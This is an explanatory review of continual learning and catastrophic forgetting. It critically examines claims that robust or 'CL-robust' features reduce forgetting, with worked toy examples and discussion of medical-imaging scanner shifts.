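# Robust and non-robust features in continual learning: forgetting, distribution shift and verification in safety-critical use

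## What are continual learning and robust features?

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks or data distributions, with little or no access to the earlier data. Its best-known problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network's performance on what it learned before tends to drop quickly and sharply when it trains on something new. Researchers studying a separate problem, the small input changes that fool neural networks, distinguish robust features, which still predict the right answer after such a change, from non-robust features, which stop predicting it or point to a wrong one. Both subjects matter for any system that keeps learning after its release, because an update can change both its accuracy on old data and the features it uses to make decisions.

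### New scanners in a hospital

When a hospital replaces a scanner, a model trained on images from the old machine may do badly on images from the new one. Perkonigg, Hofmanninger and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Dynamic memory to alleviate catastrophic forgetting in continual learning with medical imaging*. They trained a network to outline parts of the heart on MRI slices from Siemens scanners, then fed it a stream of images that shifted to GE, then Philips, and finally Canon scanners. They measured performance with the Dice score, the overlap between the network's outline and the reference outline, where 1 is a perfect match.

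Without any update, the network scored 0.763 on the Canon images. Continuing to train it as new images came in raised that to 0.848, but lowered the score on GE images from 0.763 to 0.726 and on Siemens images from 0.797 to 0.781. The update would therefore have made the network worse for a hospital still using a GE machine. The size of the GE loss is uncertain, because the updated score varied by 0.026 either way over five runs and the network without updates had only one run. The loss wasn't inevitable, since a network trained on all four makes together reached 0.798 on GE and 0.852 on Canon.

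Leaving a model unchanged also carries risks when its input data shift. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial breast-screening product on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three devices. At a single decision threshold, the product flagged 23.5% of the Siemens images and 5.0% of the Philips images. It caught 90.5% of the cancers on the Siemens device and 65.7% on the Philips, though the Philips figure is based on only 35 cancers. According to the vendor, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Software changes can also cause a shift. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* describes a software upgrade to mammography equipment that tripled the share of women an AI reader would have recalled.

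In that last case, a new threshold lowered the recall rate from 47.7% to 13.0%. Moving a threshold doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't cause forgetting, and it is the safer repair when it is enough. It was mostly enough in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), which included a silent trial of Google's system at 12 London sites. Recall rates at the two screening services were initially 11.3% and 12.3%, because the threshold had been chosen on images from 2016 and was too sensitive for images from 2023. The system's ability to rank cancers above healthy breasts had not declined, and a new threshold lowered the rates to 6.7% and 10%.

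A separate threshold for the Philips device in the Swiss study raised the share of cancers caught only to 77.1%, which was not enough. If a model ranks a device's images poorly, changing the threshold does not improve the ranking. The remaining options are to withdraw the system from that device, which Blum and colleagues raise as a possibility, or to train the model on the device's images and accept the risk of forgetting.

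The obvious way to avoid that risk is to retrain the model from scratch on old and new data together. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, report that practitioners in industry tend to do this periodically, despite the computing it requires. In medicine, the old data may no longer be available, since privacy constraints often prevent developers from storing or revisiting past patients' images, as Oh and Shin (2025) point out in *UniPrompt-CL*.

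### Three settings, and what forgetting is

Researchers divide continual learning problems by what changes over time and by what information the model has when it makes a prediction. A common toy problem splits the ten handwritten digits into five pairs and presents the pairs one after another.

In task-incremental learning, the model is also told which pair the digit comes from, so it only has to choose between two digits, such as 0 and 1. A developer can easily prevent forgetting here by keeping a separate network for each task. It is harder to make learning one task improve performance on the others. In domain-incremental learning, the model answers the same question about changing inputs, for example whether a digit is even or odd, whichever pair it comes from. The new scanner is an example of this. In class-incremental learning, the model must identify the digit out of all ten, so it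 has to distinguish a 0 from a 7 even though the two never appeared together in training. A diagnostic model that has to recognise an additional disease faces the same problem.

Networks forget because training adjusts the weights to lower the error on the current data, and nothing in that error keeps the weights near values that suited the earlier data. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, found drastic losses on old material after even a little training on new material. These results contradicted a 1986 guess by Hinton and colleagues that the many small adjustments would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. The same network can learn both tasks if their examples are interleaved, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting.

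A model can also retain old skills so firmly that it learns nothing new. The tension between retaining old skills (stability) and acquiring new ones (plasticity) is usually called the stability-plasticity dilemma. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two failures. As van de Ven and colleagues note, a model with 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as a model with the figures reversed. Researchers therefore also report backward transfer, which is the change in performance on earlier tasks after training on later ones and is negative when the model forgets.

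### Four families of methods

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the standard example of a weight penalty. After a task ends, it records the weights $\theta^*$ and estimates for each weight $i$ a number $F_i$, taken from the Fisher information, which indicates how much a small change to that weight would affect the loss on the old task. Training on new data then minimises

$$\ell_{\text{current}}(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2,$$

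so that important weights are expensive to move and unimportant ones stay cheap. Van de Ven and colleagues report success for such penalties in task- and domain-incremental problems, but in class-incremental ones they often fail to draw the boundaries between classes from different tasks.

Replay mixes old examples, usually from a small stored set called the buffer, into training on the new data. Some versions instead train a second model to generate imitations of the old examples, which can be hard to do well when the data are complex. Replay is perhaps the most widely used approach, and privacy rules obstruct it more directly than they do the others.

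Distillation constrains the network's outputs rather than its individual weights. Training penalizes the new network when its outputs on a chosen set of inputs differ from those of a saved copy of the old network. These inputs can be the new data, which avoids storing old data, but the new data may not draw on the same skills as the old data did.

The last family of methods gives different tasks different parts of the network. Some methods add capacity for each new task, as *PromptFusion* (2023) describes, while others divide a fixed network and use only certain parts for each task. Oh and Shin's method is close to this family. It adds a few prompts (small sets of learned values that steer a large network) for each new hospital or device and stores no patient images. On images of diabetic eye disease, it improved average accuracy by 2.0 percentage points over the strongest comparable method.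 In their controlled comparison, however, the advantage of sharing prompts across layers became a disadvantage on a more varied sequence of non-medical images.

In the heart-scan experiment, the continual methods traded performance on one scanner for performance on another. EWC had the highest score of these methods on the final, Canon images, 0.850, but fell to 0.738 on GE. A replay buffer of 128 images, which Perkonigg and colleagues filled to cover a variety of image styles, gave 0.840 on Canon and 0.762 on GE. The network's GE score was almost exactly the same before any update, so replay at best preserved its performance on that scanner.

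### Useful, robust and non-robust features

None of these methods directly controls which properties of the input the network uses. The vocabulary for describing these properties comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier gets them wrong. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that adversarial examples arise because classifiers use patterns that predict the label but are fragile. Many researchers had previously treated these examples as flukes of high-dimensional spaces or of limited training data.

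Their definitions cover a classification problem with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a number, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho,$$

that is, if on average its sign agrees with the label strongly enough. It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the agreement survives the worst change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

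$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test with some $\rho$ clearly above zero and fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$.

A small example shows that a feature can be useful without being robust. Suppose both labels are equally common, each input has two coordinates, $x_1 = y$ and $x_2 = 0.1y$, and an adversary may change each coordinate by up to 0.2. Scaling each coordinate to variance 1 gives the features $f_1 = x_1$ and $f_2 = 10x_2$. On clean data both features equal $y$, so both have usefulness 1. The adversary does the most damage by moving each coordinate 0.2 against the label. Then $y f_1 = 1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, while $y f_2 = 10(0.1 - 0.2) = -1$. The first feature is a little weaker but still predicts the correct label, while the second predicts the wrong label every time.

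Whether a feature is robust depends on how large a change the adversary can make, as well as on the feature itself. If changes were limited to 0.05, the second feature would still have a worst-case value of 0.5 and would count as robust.

Ordinary training has no reason to prefer either feature. A classifier that adds $f_1$ and $f_2$ with equal weight is right on every clean input, and so is one that uses $f_1$ alone. Under attack the sum has a worst-case value of $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$, so the first classifier is wrong on every input and the second is still right on every one. Adversarial training replaces the ordinary loss with the loss on the worst allowed version of each input,

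$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big],$$

and under that objective any weight on $f_2$ makes things worse, so training drives it to zero.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain such features using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They took each training image, picked another class as a target, altered the image imperceptibly until an ordinary network assigned it to the target class, and relabelled it as that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it correctly classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images when the targets were random, and 43.7% when each class had one fixed target. Training on the normal data gives 95.3%, and guessing gives 10%.

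In a companion experiment, they built a "robustified" training set, whose images keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network responds to. Ordinary training on those images produced a classifier with good accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs. So the fragility comes at least partly from the data, and a developer can reduce it by changing the data alone.

The 63.3% accuracy may partly come from robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that the altered images also carry faint robust cues for their new labels, and attributed at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in his own version of the test to these cues. The 43.7% is harder to explain this way, because with fixed targets the robust features of every image point to the wrong class, so a network that learned from them would do worse on the real test set. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that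 non-robust features need not be the only source of adversarial examples. They also acknowledge that their definition is looser than the intuition behind it, since it can count a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one as non-robust.

### Non-robust, spurious, task-specific

People often use "non-robust" as though it meant "spurious". In *Adversarially Robust Continual Learning*, for example, Khan, Bouaynaya and Rasool describe non-robust features as "spurious, generic and imperceptible". (The same group's later term, "CL-robust features", refers to features extracted with a continually trained model, whether or not they resist perturbation.) A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection to it, so it fails when the correlation changes. A task-specific feature, which some continual learning researchers call a local spurious feature,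 separates the classes seen so far but fails when new ones arrive. These are different faults, and the toy example can be extended to show a feature with each fault alone.

A third coordinate, $x_3$, equals $y$ in 90% of the training cases and $-y$ in the rest. At a second hospital, these proportions are reversed. A third class appears later, and all its members have $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ and $x_3 = 0$.

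| Feature | Perturbation of up to 0.2 | Move to the second hospital | Arrival of the third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | holds (0.8) | holds (1) | fails: same value as class +1 |
| $x_2$, scaled | fails (−1) | holds (1) | holds |
| $x_3$ | holds (0.6) | fails (−0.8) | holds |

Adversarial training against changes of 0.2 would discard $x_2$ here but keep $x_3$, because $x_3$ still agrees with the label on average after the attack. A training method that removes fragile features can therefore leave a shortcut such as $x_3$ in place.

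Real cases are similar. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses a well-known test set as its running example, in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and most waterbirds appear in front of water. The background is too large and obvious for an imperceptible change to remove, but it misleads a classifier when a landbird stands by a lake. If a network detects the water by fragile means, the feature it computes is both spurious and non-robust. The correlation between waterbirds and water exists in the world, while others come from how people collected the data, such as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Medical models have learned both obvious and obscure shortcuts, and some trained to diagnose pneumonia or dementia relied on hospital identifiers or image quality.

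Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the model's purpose. A model meant to identify habitats should rely on the lake in a photo rather than the bird.

A long neck with strings is a task-specific feature for a model that first learns to distinguish guitars from pianos. It identifies the guitar, and it is neither fragile nor accidental. When the model then has to learn violins as well, the neck is no longer enough to identify a guitar, because violins have one too.

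A fragile feature with a stable connection to the label is the hardest of the three cases to demonstrate outside a toy example. Ilyas and colleagues isolated patterns that predicted the labels of new test images, so the patterns were not accidents of one training sample. But the test images came from the same source as the training images, so the experiment doesn't show whether such patterns would still predict labels after a change of scanner.

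### Attacks and corruptions as tests

Researchers test how far a trained model depends on non-robust features by attacking it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes which direction of change in each pixel value raises the model's loss, then moves every value in its direction by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ in one step. One such step finds the worst case in the two-coordinate example because the classifier there is linear. Deep networks are nonlinear, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the direction each time and pulling the input back whenever it leaves the allowed region. This makes PGD a more demanding test than FGSM at the same $\varepsilon$.

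The region is commonly defined by an $L_\infty$ or $L_2$ limit. An $L_\infty$ limit caps the change to each pixel value separately, while an $L_2$ limit caps the overall size of the change and so permits larger changes in a few places. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, and an $L_\infty$ limit of 1/255 lets each value change by at most one step. Khan and colleagues show images at 64/255, where the distortion is easy to see. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, therefore means little without the type of attack and the value of $\varepsilon$. It is also optimistic, because a stronger attack might succeed where the one used failed.

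CIFAR-10-C is the usual test for ordinary image degradation, such as that caused by scanners or weather, which isn't chosen to make a model fail as an adversarial attack is. Hendrycks and Dietterich made it by applying 19 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption to CIFAR-10 images, each at five levels of severity, for 95 conditions in total. Plotting accuracy against severity shows whether a model's accuracy falls gradually or collapses. Neither CIFAR-10-C nor adversarial attacks put objects in front of new backgrounds, so a classifier that recognises ships by the water around them could do well on both.

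## Do models trained on robust features forget less?

The claim that robust features reduce forgetting rests mainly on three studies by Khan and colleagues, from 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 study defined robust features as those that resist perturbation, and the network trained on them finished five points below one trained on ordinary photographs. The 2023 and 2024 studies report large gains, but they define a feature as robust if it stays useful on earlier tasks, whether or not it resists perturbation. No other group seems to have published a replication.

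### Five networks and three versions of CIFAR-10

The 2022 study used the robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 that Ilyas and colleagues had released. To robustify an image $x$, their procedure starts from an unrelated training image and adjusts its pixels until an adversarially trained network responds to it almost as it responds to $x$:

$$x_r = \arg\min_{z}\ \lVert g(z) - g(x) \rVert_2 .$$

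Here $g$ gives the activations in the network's next-to-last layer. The new image takes the label of $x$. The starting image is unrelated to that label, so whatever remains of it doesn't help a network predict the label. The same procedure with an ordinarily trained network gives the non-robust version. Its images tend to look like their starting images, so their labels appear wrong.

Khan and colleagues trained five networks in the class-incremental setting. Each network learned two classes first and then one more at a time, for nine tasks in total. The buffer held 16,000 images, which is large for a training set of 50,000. For four of the networks, it contained equal parts of two versions of the images.

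| Training images | Images in the buffer | Final accuracy on clean images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 88.20 ± 0.48 |
| Standard | Standard and robust | 85.99 ± 0.77 |
| Robust | Robust and standard | 83.12 ± 1.9 |
| Standard | Standard and non-robust | 82.72 ± 0.49 |
| Non-robust | Non-robust and standard | 80.40 ± 1.6 |

Training on ordinary photographs gave the best result, and the 2.7-point gap between robust and non-robust training is small compared with the spread over five runs. Any gap may also not come entirely from forgetting, because a network trained on altered images might do worse on real ones even if it learned all ten classes together. Joint training on each version of the images would settle this, but the study didn't include it. As classes were added, the robust-trained network matched the best of the others on the first two, then lost accuracy steeply when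 the third arrived. Khan and colleagues attribute the drop to robust features being specific to one class and carrying over little to the next.

Robust images did help with degraded inputs. On CIFAR-10-C, the robust-trained network had the highest average accuracy on 12 of the 19 corruptions, and the two networks that used non-robust images had the lowest on all 19. The robust-trained network also did best on attacked images, followed by the network that had robust images only in its buffer.

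The attack results are weaker evidence than the corruption results. Khan and colleagues computed the perturbations on a separate network, a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, and showed the same altered images to all five networks. Attacks often transfer from one network to another, and Ilyas and colleagues argue that this happens because independently trained networks tend to learn similar non-robust features. A network trained on robustified images probably shares fewer of those features with the VGG16, so an attack computed on the VGG16 may fail against it for that reason alone.

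The control is to attack each network with perturbations computed on that same network. The choice of attack still matters, because PGD can overestimate robustness. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes a test that uses AutoAttack, a more reliable attack, on networks trained on robustified CIFAR-10 images.

### Did non-robust features transfer backwards?

The network trained on non-robust images scored about 45% on the first two classes, and its average rose to about 52% after the third, while the averages of the other four networks fell. Khan and colleagues call this backward transfer and conclude that non-robust features carry knowledge from one task to another. They suggest that training on such features might match or beat ordinary training over a much longer sequence.

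Random guessing between two classes would give 50% accuracy. A network at 45% has learned nothing that helps it classify real images of those classes, so it has almost nothing to forget.

The rise in the average also doesn't show that accuracy on the first two classes rose. After two tasks, the average is

$$\text{ACC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(R_{2,1} + R_{2,2}),$$

where $R_{2,1}$ is the accuracy on the first task at that point and $R_{2,2}$ the accuracy on the new class. For an average of 52%, $R_{2,1}$ is above 45% only if $R_{2,2}$ is below 59%. Networks in this setting tend to favour the newest class. If this one recognised 90% of the new images, it was right on only 14% of the first task's images, which would be severe forgetting.

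Standard images also entered the training at the same point. During the first task, the buffer holds no old examples, so the network sees only non-robust images. From the second task on, half of the replayed images are standard. A full buffer divided evenly would hold 4,000 of the 5,000 standard images in each of the first two classes. The later improvement may come from those images and have little to do with non-robust features.

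To test the claim, the experiment could use a buffer containing only non-robust images and report accuracy on the first two classes after every task. Training a network on only the buffer's standard photographs would show how much of the final 80.40% could be due to those photographs.

### The CL-robust dataset

In *The Importance of Robust Features in Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Khan, Bouaynaya and Rasool (2023) took their images from a continually trained network instead of an adversarially trained one. They hypothesised that networks forget because the features they learn don't generalise to new tasks. If so, training on images that contain only features that survive continual learning should reduce forgetting.

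To find such features they first trained a network by replay, with a buffer of 1,000 images, and called it the oracle. The algorithm for making the dataset is short:

1. Start with an empty dataset.
2. Take a training image $x$ with its label $y$.
3. Find an image that draws the same response from the oracle $f^o$:

$$x_{\text{cl}} = \arg\min_{z \in [0,1]^d}\ \lVert f^{o}(z) - f^{o}(x) \rVert_2^2 ,$$

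where $d$ is the number of pixel values and each value lies between 0 and 1.

4. Add $x_{\text{cl}}$ to the dataset with the label $y$, and go on to the next image.

The oracle's responses to old classes drift as it learns new ones, so Khan and colleagues repeated the extraction for all earlier classes after each task. They then used several continual learning methods to train new networks on the resulting "CL-robust" images and, for comparison, on standard CIFAR-10. The methods included DER (dynamically expanding representation), which adds capacity for new tasks, and PODNet, which keeps a network's internal responses close to those of its earlier version.

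| Method | Nine tasks: standard → CL-robust (%) | Five tasks (%) | Two tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 11.11 → 13.0 | 19.6 → 21.03 | 45.31 → 51.48 |
| EWC | 19.39 → 25.71 | 20.05 → 28.33 | 46.73 → 54.07 |
| Replay | 55.06 → 75.86 | 62.18 → 78.29 | 63.9 → 80.77 |
| DER | 52.42 → 70.13 | 65.65 → 81.74 | 71.6 → 87.32 |
| PODNet | 55.14 → 72.71 | 59.62 → 76.94 | 80.09 → 85.82 |

A network trained on all ten standard classes together reached 94.8%.

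Every score went up, and the gains for replay, DER and PODNet over nine tasks are far larger than the spread between runs. But plain fine-tuning is the most direct test of the hypothesis, because it has no other protection against forgetting. In the nine-task version, the last task has only one class. A network that assigns every image to that class scores 100% on the last task and 0% on the other eight, an average of 11.11%. Ordinary fine-tuning scored exactly that, and fine-tuning with CL-robust images scored 13.0%. If the network trained on CL-robust images still recognised the last class perfectly, its accuracy on the other eight tasks averaged about 2%.

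CL-robust images gave almost no benefit to a network that had no other way of retaining old tasks. If poor features were the main cause of forgetting, better ones should have clearly helped such a network. The results better fit the narrower idea that the altered images make a small memory of old examples more effective.

### What the oracle may pass on

The oracle was a replay network with a small buffer. Ordinary replay reached 55.06% over nine tasks, but Khan and colleagues do not give the oracle's score. If it was close to that, replay on the oracle's images beat the oracle by about 20 points. That is possible, since the images come with their true labels, but it is then important to know what information the images contain.

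The main worry is that the extracted images may contain information about later tasks. If the oracle has already seen all ten classes when the procedure shapes an image of an airplane, matching all of the oracle's outputs puts into the pixels how much that airplane resembles a ship or a bird, as well as its class. A new network that trains on airplanes and cars in its first task would then get hints about classes it hasn't trained on. The published algorithm runs one oracle over the whole dataset, and Khan and colleagues don't specify whether the new networks trained on images from each stage of the oracle or from its final stage. Repeating the extraction for earlier classes also requires the original images of those classes, which a continual learner isn't supposed to have.

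Work on distillation shows that a network's outputs can carry information about examples it has memorised. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), a teacher network memorised points with random labels from 20 classes, so there was no pattern to learn. A student trained on the teacher's full outputs for 60% of the points got about 66% of the remaining points right, compared with about 6%, close to guessing, for a student trained on the class labels alone. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (2025) describes synthetic images that look nothing like the private data but still pass a teacher's memorised examples to a student.

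In both cases the student also learned from the teacher's outputs. Khan and colleagues trained their networks on CL-robust images and ordinary labels, so any leak would have to come through the pixels alone. The teacher-student experiments make such a leak plausible but don't demonstrate it.

Freezing each task's images when the oracle finishes that task would keep information about later classes out of them. If most of the gain then disappeared, leakage of that information would be the likely reason. It would also help to make the images with a network trained on all classes jointly. If those images worked just as well, the gain would not depend on the oracle's continual training.

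Ilyas and colleagues also trained new networks with a different architecture from the one used to create the images, and got the same results. This is evidence that the images were not just an encoding of the source network's weights. The 2023 study lacks this control, since all its experiments used the same 34-layer architecture.

Ilyas and colleagues state that they tested on the original, unmodified test set. Khan and colleagues do not state this in their 2023 paper, and they link to no code, so they may have passed the test images through the oracle too. If they did, each test image would have carried the oracle's response to the original, and the scores would be too high. Scoring the trained networks on both the original and the converted test images would settle the question and take an afternoon.

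### Robust Rehearsal

Khan, Bouaynaya and Rasool acknowledged that the 2023 method has limited practical use, because a developer who already has a good continually trained network has little need to make images with it for training another one. In *Brain-Inspired Continual Learning* (2024), they therefore let the learning network make its own images, a method they call Robust Rehearsal. The name and design come from the way sleeping brains are thought to replay compressed versions of waking experience.

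After each task, the method chooses some images of the new classes to keep. For each of these targets $x_t$, it takes a source image from a different class and changes the source's pixels to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \alpha \lVert x - x_t \rVert_2^2 + \sum_i \beta_i \lVert f^i(x) - f^i(x_t) \rVert_2^2 + \gamma \lVert f(x) - f(x_t) \rVert_2^2 .$$

The terms make the image more like the target in its pixels, the network's internal responses $f^i$, and the final outputs $f$. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta_i$ and $\gamma$ set how much each term counts. After about 30,000 steps, the result is a blurred, dreamlike picture with some of the target's features. The memory stores this picture and the original photograph, and the network rehearses both while it learns the next task.

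The network's responses change with every task, so the method also updates the old pictures, a step called re-consolidation. It runs the same minimisation with the current network, starting from the previous distilled picture and using the stored original as the target. This avoids the most obvious leak in the 2023 design, because no picture can reflect a class the network has not yet seen, but it requires extra computation between tasks.

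On CIFAR-10 with nine tasks, replay scored 77.34% with Robust Rehearsal, slightly above the 75.86% with the CL-robust dataset. The description of Robust Rehearsal includes no step that alters test images, so this result also makes it less likely that altered test images explain the 2023 scores. Khan and colleagues write that Robust Rehearsal generally outperformed the CL-robust dataset, but it scored lower in three of their nine comparisons. DER scored 74.16% with Robust Rehearsal and 81.74% with the CL-robust dataset over five tasks, and 83.92% and 87.32% over two. PODNet also scored lower with Robust Rehearsal over two tasks.

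They then tried the method on two harder datasets. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with only 500 training images each. The helicopter dataset contains frames from a cockpit camera in a Sikorsky S-76, and the network must sort them into nine attitudes, such as level, nose up, or nose down with a roll to one side.

| Method | CIFAR-100, ten tasks: without → with Robust Rehearsal (%) | Helicopter, eight tasks (%) |
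|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 66.74 → 73.66 | 44.98 → 48.32 |
| PODNet | 62.22 → 72.04 | 51.27 → 58.96 |
| DER | 71.44 → 79.09 | 50.83 → 60.97 |
| WA | 67.34 → 72.25 | 43.61 → 45.72 |
| FOSTER | 69.19 → 74.09 | 48.69 → 54.59 |
| BiC | 65.78 → 72.01 | 37.51 → 41.63 |

The methods new to this table all combine stored examples with distillation or a correction of the bias towards new classes. Robust Rehearsal improved all six methods in every division of both datasets. The gains ranged from about 3 to 14 points on CIFAR-100 and from under 1 to about 10 points on the helicopter images.

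In one strange CIFAR-100 result, DER with Robust Rehearsal improved from 76.39% to 81.74% as the number of tasks grew from 5 to 20, coming close to the 84.45% for training on all classes at once. Without Robust Rehearsal, DER got slightly worse as the number of tasks grew, as one would expect. Khan and colleagues take the larger gains over long sequences as a sign that the method scales. That would be remarkable, and this is the result that most needs independent replication.

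The helicopter result is the closest of these to a safety-critical use. The best continual method recognised 60.97% of the attitudes over eight tasks, well below the 88.6% for joint training. The 225,000 images come from only ten flights lasting about seven hours in total, or roughly nine images per second. If training and test images come from the same flights, many test images are nearly identical to training images, and the scores are weak evidence of performance on a new flight or another aircraft. Holding out whole flights for testing would measure performance on new flights.

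### How much of the gain comes from extra images?

Khan and colleagues say that Robust Rehearsal differs from ordinary replay only in adding distilled images to the memory. The memory holds each original alongside its distilled version, so a nominal memory of 1,024 images seems to contain up to 2,048. A fair comparison would give ordinary replay the same number of images.

Their own experiment with ten memory sizes allows a rough version of that comparison, because each size is about double the one before. These are the scores for nine tasks on CIFAR-10:

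| Nominal memory size | Ordinary replay (%) | Robust Rehearsal (%) | Ordinary replay with twice the memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 20.92 | 29.12 | 28.91 |
| 128 | 28.91 | 42.77 | 31.54 |
| 256 | 31.54 | 47.01 | 41.91 |
| 512 | 41.91 | 59.20 | 55.77 |
| 1,024 | 55.77 | 76.42 | 65.94 |
| 4,096 | 73.26 | 85.06 | 79.59 |

At a size of 64, twice as many real photographs would have done just as well. At 1,024, the extra photographs account for about half of the 21-point gain, and the distilled pictures are still about 10 points better. The averages have standard errors or deviations of 2 to 5 points, which make the small differences unreliable, but not the one at 1,024. In the five-task version, extra photographs match Robust Rehearsal at a size of 256 and fall about 9 points short at 1,024. So the number of images explains a good part of the improvement, though apparently not all of it.

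The remainder doesn't have to come from robust features. Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images, and it can improve a buffer without any claim about robust features. In *Fixed Anchors Are Not Enough* (2026), buffers of 200 to 1,000 distilled images gave higher accuracy than same-sized buffers of randomly chosen real images in class-incremental training on the large ImageNet-1K dataset. *Data-Distill-Net* (2025) describes a buffer distilled from the current data and the previous buffer, which resembles re-consolidation. Filling half of an equal-sized memory with images from a method like these would show whether "CL-robust" images have any special value.

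Distilled pictures might also help simply by adding variety. In a follow-up by the same group, *Adversarially Diversified Rehearsal Memory (ADRM)*, Khan, Rasool and Bouaynaya (2024) point out that a network which keeps rehearsing the same few examples becomes too specialised on them and generalises badly. If variety explains the benefit, ordinary photographs with stronger random distortions could provide some of it.

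### Higher accuracy and less forgetting

The 2023 and 2024 papers report the average accuracy at the end of training and treat a higher value as less forgetting, but this accuracy can rise while forgetting stays the same. Suppose a network scores 70% on each old task right after learning it and 50% at the end. If better images raise both figures by 20 points, final accuracy goes from 50% to 70%, but the network still loses 20 points per task.

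This objection matters less for the CIFAR-10 results. When classes arrive one at a time, networks usually recognise the newest class almost perfectly, as the fine-tuning score of 11.11% indicates. That leaves little room for better initial learning, so most of the 20-point improvement in replay over nine tasks probably comes from better retention. On CIFAR-100 and the helicopter images, initial accuracy had more room to improve, so final accuracy alone can't separate better initial learning from better retention.

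Reporting each task's accuracy right after learning and again at the end would separate initial learning from retention. *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) reports both accuracy and forgetting. On CIFAR-100, its method raised iCaRL's accuracy from 49.82% to 53.2% and lowered forgetting from 27.47% to 23.07%, which shows that retention improved.

That iCaRL baseline is well below the 64% to 68% that Khan and colleagues report for the same method on CIFAR-100 without a large first task. Different buffers, architectures or task divisions may explain the gap. It would also arise if the 2024 figures were averages over all training stages, which run higher than the final score the paper defines. Either way, the two papers' absolute scores are not comparable.

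### Two meanings of "robust"

The 2024 paper drops the perturbation from the definition of a robust feature that the 2022 study used. A feature $f_t$ of the network at task $t$ is CL-robust if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y_{t-\tau} \cdot f_t(x_{t-\tau})\,\big] \ge \gamma_t \quad \text{for every } \tau = 0, \dots, t-1,$$

that is, if it still agrees with the labels on the current task and on every earlier one. A change to a single pixel could reverse such a feature and it would still qualify. In fact, Khan and colleagues note that their CL-robust images look like adversarially altered ones, and conclude that CL-robust features and adversarially non-robust features can coexist.

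The new definition is also close to a definition of not forgetting, since a network whose features all remain useful on every earlier task has more or less retained those tasks. The claim that CL-robust features reduce forgetting is therefore nearly a tautology. The actual finding is that rehearsing a certain kind of synthetic image raised final accuracy, and this may well hold up. The 2023 paper presents its results as agreeing with the work on adversarial robustness, but they are not evidence that resistance to perturbation reduces forgetting.

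An experiment to connect the two meanings would make images with four networks. Two would learn all classes jointly and two in sequence, and one of each pair would use adversarial training. The experiment would then train new networks on each set of images and score them separately for forgetting on unmodified test images and for accuracy under attacks computed on the new networks themselves, because a good score on one doesn't imply a good score on the other. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) criticises a similar gap in research on pretrained models that control robots from images and instructions. Several studies found almost no forgetting, but none checked whether the models could still do the learned tasks when the inputs shifted.

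Newer studies that combine adversarial methods with continual learning have mixed results. *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (2025) reports that adversarial training accelerates forgetting. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports both less forgetting and better robustness. Its method uses perturbations to smooth a network's responses and to bring its representations of different tasks closer together. Aligning the representations could reduce forgetting even if the network still uses the same input features, so this result supports the original claim only indirectly.

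### Accounts of forgetting that don't involve robustness

Whether a model forgets a feature may depend on how later tasks use it rather than on how robust it is. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) analyses a toy model in which a network encodes a known set of features and each task reads out some of them. Training on a new task leaves a feature unchanged if the task doesn't involve it, and a feature that both tasks use in the same way also survives. A feature is at risk when the new task uses it differently, and resisting perturbation gives it no special protection. The model assumes that the features are known in advance, and weight decay (a common training rule that shrinks all weights) can still erode unused features, so real networks may not follow this pattern as closely.

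*On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) puts the cause in the weights. If training on the old task ended at a minimum of its loss, a small update $\Delta\theta$ raises that loss by approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\,\Delta\theta ,$$

where $H$ describes how sharply the old loss curves in each direction. An update in a flat direction costs little, and one in a sharply curved direction costs a lot. The study found that random updates caused negligible forgetting, while real updates lined up with the sharp directions and made forgetting about a thousand times worse. "Adversarial" here refers to a harmful change in the weights and has nothing to do with altered inputs.

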